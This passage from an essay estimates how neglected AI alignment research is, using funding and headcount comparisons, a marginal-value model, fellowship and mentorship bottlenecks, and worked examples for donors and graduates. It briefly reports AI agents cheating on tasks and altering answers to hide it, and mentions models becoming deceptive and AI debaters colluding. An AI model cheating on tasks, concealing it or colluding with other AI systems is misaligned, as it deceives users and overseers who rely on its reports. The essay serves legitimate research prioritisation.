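Outside AI, misalignment is still unusually neglected for such a serious problem. 80,000 Hours compares rough orders of magnitude for yearly spending, based on government money and grants:

| Problem | Yearly spending | Score for neglectedness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $100 billion | 0 |
| Catastrophic pandemics | $10 billion | 2 |
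| AI alignment and control | $1 billion | 4 |

The scores apply 80,000 Hours' usual scale. The organisation deliberately used high estimates for pandemics and AI, so the true gap between them and climate change could be larger. The climate figure leaves out more than $1 trillion in other finance, which seems right for this purpose because most investors who build profitable solar farms would have done so without a donor's help.

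Catastrophic pandemics get ten times as much money as misalignment if both fields are defined broadly, but no more if they are defined narrowly. The world spent about $130 billion on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks in 2024, but much of that went to known diseases and would not help against a new engineered one. 80,000 Hours thinks that less than $100 million went to the measures that seem most effective in the worst cases. That is about the same as the minimum for outside spending on alignment, which is $90 million to $105 million a year.

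80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend about $400 million a year on ending factory farming, though it affects around a trillion animals. Manifund's figures for AI safety funders total $570 million for 2025. Both totals are broad, so the comparison is reasonable, and by it AI safety is the less neglected problem. Spending that is clearly for alignment is much lower, but it would have to be compared with an equally narrow part of the work on farmed animals.

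Global health is a much larger field than any of these, and 80,000 Hours estimates that AI risks get less than 1% as much investment. If the two problems were equally large and returns to investment were logarithmic, an additional person working on AI risks would do about 100 times as much good, on average, as one working on global health. This calculation covers AI risks as a whole, so it supports work on coups or gradual disempowerment at least as well as work on misalignment.

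Comparisons of staff are easier to get wrong than comparisons of money. 80,000 Hours contrasts its 1,000 people in alignment and control with the "millions of people working on climate change or global health". A reader of McAleese's survey made a similar comparison with climate jobs, and another correctly objected that the government's definition of "green jobs" covers work that isn't research. People who install solar panels are applying an existing solution, while alignment researchers are still looking for one, so they should be compared with the scientists who develop better panels or study the climate. A count as broad as the one for green jobs would also include everyone who works to keep AI products behaving as intended, including the staff who watch the monitors and handle reports of abuse.

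Comparisons with large scientific projects depend heavily on who is counted. By McAleese's rough figures, the ITER fusion experiment has a full-time workforce of about 5,000, including 2,000 engineers and scientists. His 604 technical researchers equal 12% of the larger number and 30% of the smaller. For CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, he gave about 3,000 researchers on site and about 15,000 collaborators worldwide, many of whom presumably have other work as well. Since the 604 leave out most part-time contributors to alignment, the on-site figure is the fairer comparison, and by that measure the technical field in 2025 was about a fifth the size of CERN.

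## What one more researcher or dollar adds

McAleese's count of technical researchers doubled from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, which by the k/R rule halves the value of adding one more researcher if nothing else changes. The value of an extra dollar has fallen even more. In 2016, an extra $1 million would have raised the whole field's spending by 15%. Alignment spending outside the companies is now at least $90 million to $105 million a year, and another $1 million would raise that by about 1%.

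### Correcting the head count

People who doubt that most present work will help with superintelligence should count f × R researchers instead of R, where f is the fraction whose work they expect to help. Plausible values of f range from about 0.1 to nearly 1. The low end fits the shortest lists of people working directly on superintelligence.

| f | Relevant researchers in 2022 | Relevant researchers in 2025 | Value of the next relevant researcher in 2025 |
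|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 60 | k/60 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 300 | k/300 |
| 1 | 300 | 600 | k/600 |

If the field doubles and f stays the same, the value in every row halves, but f may have fallen. For example, Google DeepMind's main safety team moved towards current models. If f dropped from 0.5 to 0.25 while the field doubled, the relevant group stayed at 150 people and the value of joining it did not fall.

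A low f makes newcomers more valuable only if they do the relevant work. Someone who picked a project at random would have a chance f of doing it, so their expected value would be f × k/(f × R) = k/R, the same as if all the work counted. Pessimism about present methods is therefore a reason to choose projects carefully, but it doesn't make joining the field in general more valuable.

A higher estimate of the risk raises the value of all relevant work in proportion. Someone who thought in 2022 that misalignment had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and now thinks 10%, should value the next researcher as highly as before, because their estimate of the risk and the size of the field have both doubled. But if they raised their estimate because alignment turned out to be harder than they thought, k has fallen, which offsets some of the increase.

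A nearer deadline also raises the value of work done now, because fewer people will have contributed by then. Suppose the field has always grown by 25% a year, roughly the rate that McAleese's and Todd's counts suggest. By the time it has 600 people, it has done about 2,700 person-years of work. If the dangerous system arrives T years later:

> total effort by the deadline ≈ 2,700 × 1.25^T person-years
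>
> T = 10: about 25,000
>
> T = 5: about 8,200

A person-year of work today is about three times as large a share of the total if the deadline is five years away instead of ten, because the total is 8,200 person-years instead of 25,000. At this growth rate the field doubles about every three years, so a deadline three years nearer offsets one doubling of the field. The gain for a whole career is smaller, because the person also has less time to work. Five person-years out of 8,200 is about 1.5 times as large a share as ten out of 25,000. Some research also takes longer than five years to become useful.

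By the same reasoning, growth that people already expected shouldn't lower their estimate of what one more researcher adds. McAleese's 2022 curve predicted 484 researchers for 2025, and he found 604. Someone who had planned on 484 should cut their estimate by about a fifth, provided the field stays a quarter larger than planned. Only people who had assumed the field would stay at 300 should halve it.

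### Work that somebody would do anyway

Companies have to solve some alignment problems before they have anything to sell. The researcher Ben Garfinkel gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for minimising dust. It might throw out valuables because they are dusty, or rip open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy that robot, so its maker has a strong reason to teach it what people really want. Training with human feedback is a real example, which 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes as an alignment technique that has helped to control models and arguably sped up the whole field.

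Academics may supply even more. A 2020 post on the EA Forum argued that university researchers were contributing at least as much, to the nearest order of magnitude, as the people who worked on AI safety by name. It estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and then asked how much of their work was relevant:

> relevant share = C × CS × SL + S × SL

C is the share of AI research that improves capabilities, and S is the share that makes existing systems safer. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also makes existing systems safer, and SL is the fraction of that safety work that also helps make far more capable systems safer. The post assumed that a unit of this overlapping work was worth a fifth of a unit of dedicated work.

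With made-up inputs of 90,000 academics, C at 90%, S at 5%, CS at 5% and SL at 10%, the model gives a relevant share of 0.95%, or 855 people. After the discount, they count as 171 dedicated researchers. Adding them to a field of 600 lowers the value of the next person by 22%.

The answer depends heavily on the discount. One commenter thought that working on a relevant topic without having catastrophe in mind might make the work anywhere from 10% to 98% less useful. In the example, the 855 academics would equal about 770 dedicated researchers at a 10% discount and lower the value of the next person by 56%, while at a 98% discount they would equal about 17 and lower it by 3%. Nobody has measured the discount, so the model can't be used to determine how neglected alignment is.

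The post's critics mostly accepted that some academic work helps. One thought the core problems needed people's full attention and credited the dedicated community with about 70% of the value produced so far. Another said that almost every cause gets indirect help, and that it would be odd to call animal welfare well resourced because many academics study animals. Todd made the same point about rankings, arguing that indirect work lowers alignment's position only if alignment gets more of it than other problems do.

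A commenter who brought AI models into hospital radiology clinics said that companies badly needed models that could cope with unfamiliar scans, and were building extra models to catch images of the wrong body part. But the commenter thought that over 90% of academic work on explaining AI decisions did little to show how the models worked.

The post also predicted that academics would do more safety work over time, which fits the growing share of safety papers from outside the dedicated organisations. The author still thought alignment was highly neglected for its importance, and the post is better read as a guide to choosing projects. A newcomer who fixes a fault that a company would have fixed six months later brings the fix forward by six months, but adds much more by working on a problem nobody else would have looked at.

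### Failures that incentives miss

Companies have more reason to fix failures that customers notice and complain about, such as a chatbot insulting them or an agent deleting their files, than failures customers never see. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, described agents that cheated on their tasks and then altered their answers to hide it. A customer who got such an answer might be satisfied. Companies still have some reason to look for hidden cheating, since it may come out later.

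Working on problems that will first appear in much more capable systems brings in no revenue now, but a company that waits for them to show up in a product may act too late. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would be too damaging. Fear of lawsuits mainly encourages companies to prevent smaller harms, such as data breaches, because a court can make them pay for those, while nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

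A company may also have reason to keep a finding to itself. Evidence that its main training method makes models deceptive could scare off customers and lead to regulation. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreements. OpenAI has since published many cases of its agents misbehaving, but companies still decide what to disclose. This makes outside researchers who can study the same questions independently more valuable.

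### Short of leaders, crowded at the entrance

Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage that summer. Yet the fellowships together expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, though this counts some people more than once. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and another programme, SPAR, and 16 more who had done so between MATS and two others.

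At the same time, organisations say they can't find the people they need. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring suffers, so organisations without spare mentors hire people who can already work alone, even when they have money for more staff.

Suppose the field has 100 research leaders and each can supervise three juniors, so it has room for 300 juniors. If 600 people qualify, one more qualified applicant adds nothing, because someone else would have filled the place. One more leader adds their own work and makes room for three more juniors. The k/R rule treats all researchers as interchangeable, so it averages these two very different values.

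Training juniors should eventually produce more leaders, but the shortage of leaders slows this down. People who need supervision can't get hired, so they don't get the experience that would let them supervise others. Employers also rely heavily on references from researchers they trust, which are hard to get without having worked in the field. Recruiting from other professions is slow too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people averaging 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy found entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

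The field lacks people whom others trust to choose good research questions, a skill that the interviewees called research taste. People willing to mentor are not scarce. MATS went from accepting every mentor who applied in 2022 to accepting only 27% for its winter 2026 programme. Good mentoring also takes a lot of people. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports about 100 mentors for a cohort of about 120 fellows.

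The same shortage makes money harder to spend. Resolution names the lack of experienced researchers for founding teams as one of the main obstacles to using the available funds. It doesn't plan to hire people who need much mentoring, which it concedes could leave juniors with fewer openings. Good operations managers are also hard to find, and without one an organisation may be unable to take on more researchers. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. They would each have to give away an average of $31 million to $62 million to distribute the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for the year.

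Lack of access to models limits researchers outside the AI companies, however talented they are. Companies have to make a model safer without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and MATS Research reports that nobody outside a frontier company can study how they do this. Resolution predicts that companies will hold back their strongest models for long periods and share them only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security, which a small group can't easily afford. An extra researcher outside the companies can therefore add most on problems that don't need the newest model, such as theory or experiments on models that anyone can download.

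### When AI does much of the research

A head count says less about the size of the field once each researcher directs AI systems that do part of the work. Write a for the AI labour available to each researcher, measured in full-time people:

> effective field = people × (1 + a)

With a = 4, 600 people do the work of 3,000. A newcomer with no computing budget adds k/3,000, while one with as much AI labour as everyone else adds five times that, or k/600, the same as a newcomer added before AI labour existed. A donor who pays a salary but no computing costs would get a fifth of that value. Fellowships have taken this into account. For its autumn 2026 programme, MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing.

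Resolution expects most of its impact to come from successful automation, which needs a lot of computing. It first set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, and was preparing to raise at least ten times as much if its early work went well. A billion dollars would be $12.5 million for each of 80 staff, far more than their salaries. If other groups follow, spending will become a better measure of the field's size than headcount.

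But computing power is of little use without people who can tell good research from bad. Managers told MATS Research that senior engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it and produce software that someone else has to rewrite. Within two to five years, the managers' organisations expect to need fewer juniors to run experiments and more people with good judgement. This is a forecast by 23 people, and MATS Research hasn't formally checked how its 2024 forecasts turned out. But it fits Bowkis and colleagues' argument that running experiments will be easier for AI than judging what they prove.

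If only 100 of the 600 researchers can check AI-written research, and checking is what limits the field's progress, then R is 100 for the next person who can check it, and that person adds k/100. Someone who only runs experiments may add almost nothing. Automation could therefore make the judgement needed for checking more neglected even as the total amount of research grows rapidly. AI labour also speeds up capabilities research, which brings the deadline nearer.

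### Joining a company or working outside

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio asks safety-minded staff at these companies whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity to the brink of disaster. He argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be worse. He doesn't condemn those who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders.

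Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, which he founded. He wrote that it lacks time and people. It needs money less, since Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work the same month.

Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, defends working at a frontier AI company. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence now. But he believes, with less confidence than he would like, that Anthropic does more good than harm, because a frontier company can do things outsiders can't, such as setting an example of good testing or sharing credible evidence of danger. He also thinks a particular person's work there could be good even if the company does more harm than good.

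He takes several objections seriously. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry about AI risk, and he accepts that he is adding to this problem. His colleagues and his shares in the company might change his views, so he plans to keep in touch with people who disagree and to stay financially able to leave. He also negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, and would consider leaving strongly justified if he didn't have that freedom in practice.

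80,000 Hours considers some safety and security roles at frontier companies among the best jobs available, but thinks most other roles there mainly speed up the race. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway, because the company probably expects the person it hires to do the job better than the next candidate, and doing harmful work better causes more harm.

The k/R rule can help a researcher choose between two safety jobs. Suppose again that 500 people work on present models and 100 on methods meant to scale, and that both kinds of work matter equally. A researcher who moves from the larger group to the smaller one goes from adding about k/500 to about k/100. Staying is better only if access to the company's models makes the researcher more than five times as productive as they would be in the new job. If the company hires a replacement, the case for leaving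 is stronger, because someone else continues the old work.

That calculation applies to someone whose team the company would fund anyway, but not to someone investigating a failure that only insiders can see, because no outsider could take over the work. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, adds that rivals would be pleased if the company withdrew from the race, since they could recruit the people who want to be at the frontier. His argument is about a whole company, though, so it is much less informative about an individual researcher's choice.

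Staff have had influence from inside, as with OpenAI's political activities, and after leaving. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, OpenAI's former governance lead, who became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR because he doubts that governments will restrain AI development while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing. Some people stay inside to raise the alarm in an emergency, but this works only if they are senior enough to learn of the emergency.

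Bengio's advice seems right for many people who work on production alignment, especially those with the experience to lead a team elsewhere. It seems wrong for people whose work depends on access that nobody outside has, provided they can still speak up and would leave if they had to.

### A funder with $3 million a year

A donor with $3 million a year to spend on alignment may now have less reason to choose theory, which few people worked on until mid-2026. If LawZero spends its $200 million over five years and Resolution spends $36 million a year, theory will get about $80 million a year instead of $12 million, and the next dollar for it will be worth about 15% of what it was.

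The donor could pay for more fellowships instead. Living costs and computing for each fellow come to $13,000 a month for ten weeks, so $3 million would fund about 100 fellows. If the shortage of supervisors means only five of them get jobs that wouldn't otherwise have existed, the grant adds 0.8% to a field of 604.

A third option is to recruit new research leaders. Suppose three experienced researchers from neighbouring fields cost $250,000 each, and nine juniors cost $100,000 each. Computing for all twelve at the MATS rate costs about $1.15 million a year. The total is $2.8 million, which leaves $200,000 for administration. The team adds 2% to the field, or 1% if half the team would have formed anyway.

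On these assumptions, the donor should fund the team if three suitable leaders exist. The team should work on a problem that companies have little reason to study and that doesn't need their newest models. Collusion between the AI systems in a debate, which few researchers have studied, would be a good choice. If no such leaders turn up within a few months, the money would be better spent on computing for good researchers who are short of it.

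The donor's grant also adds less if Coefficient Giving would have paid for the project anyway. Jake Mendel, who makes technical grants there, says that when it isn't doing something useful, the reason is often that nobody has had time to think about it. So a small donor who finds and checks a project can add something that a larger donor's money doesn't. A higher estimate of the risk would raise the value of all three grants equally, so it matters only if the donor is also considering other problems, such as AI-enabled coups.

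### A graduate choosing a first job

A recent machine learning graduate who wants to work on alignment should probably start by applying for fellowships. If she has a 5% chance at each of six programmes, and their decisions are independent, her chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. Because the programmes look for similar things, a typical applicant's chance is lower and a very strong applicant's is higher. Applying to all six might take her only 10 to 15 hours, and a fellowship could give her the references that employers rely on.

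She still probably won't get an offer. Reapplying every few months would keep her in the crowded part of the field. She could instead spend three years in industry learning to run projects, work in large codebases and judge what AI writes. She might learn these skills fastest at a frontier company. If she goes there, she should avoid jobs that mainly make models more capable, and decide in advance when she will reconsider.

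Suppose she has a 40% chance of returning to alignment as someone who can lead three juniors. She would then add four people's work a year, which makes 1.6 on average. Or she could take an operations job at a safety organisation now, if she can get one, and free it to hire one more researcher. With T years until the deadline:

> training first: 1.6 × (T − 3) researcher-years
>
> operations now: T researcher-years

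The two options are equal if eight years are left. With ten years left, training first gives about 11 researcher-years and operations gives 10. With five years left, training first gives about 3 and operations gives 5. The 40% is a guess, and a graduate who would be miserable in operations should value that option less. But if she expects dangerous systems within five years, she should look for work that is useful now, even if it isn't research.
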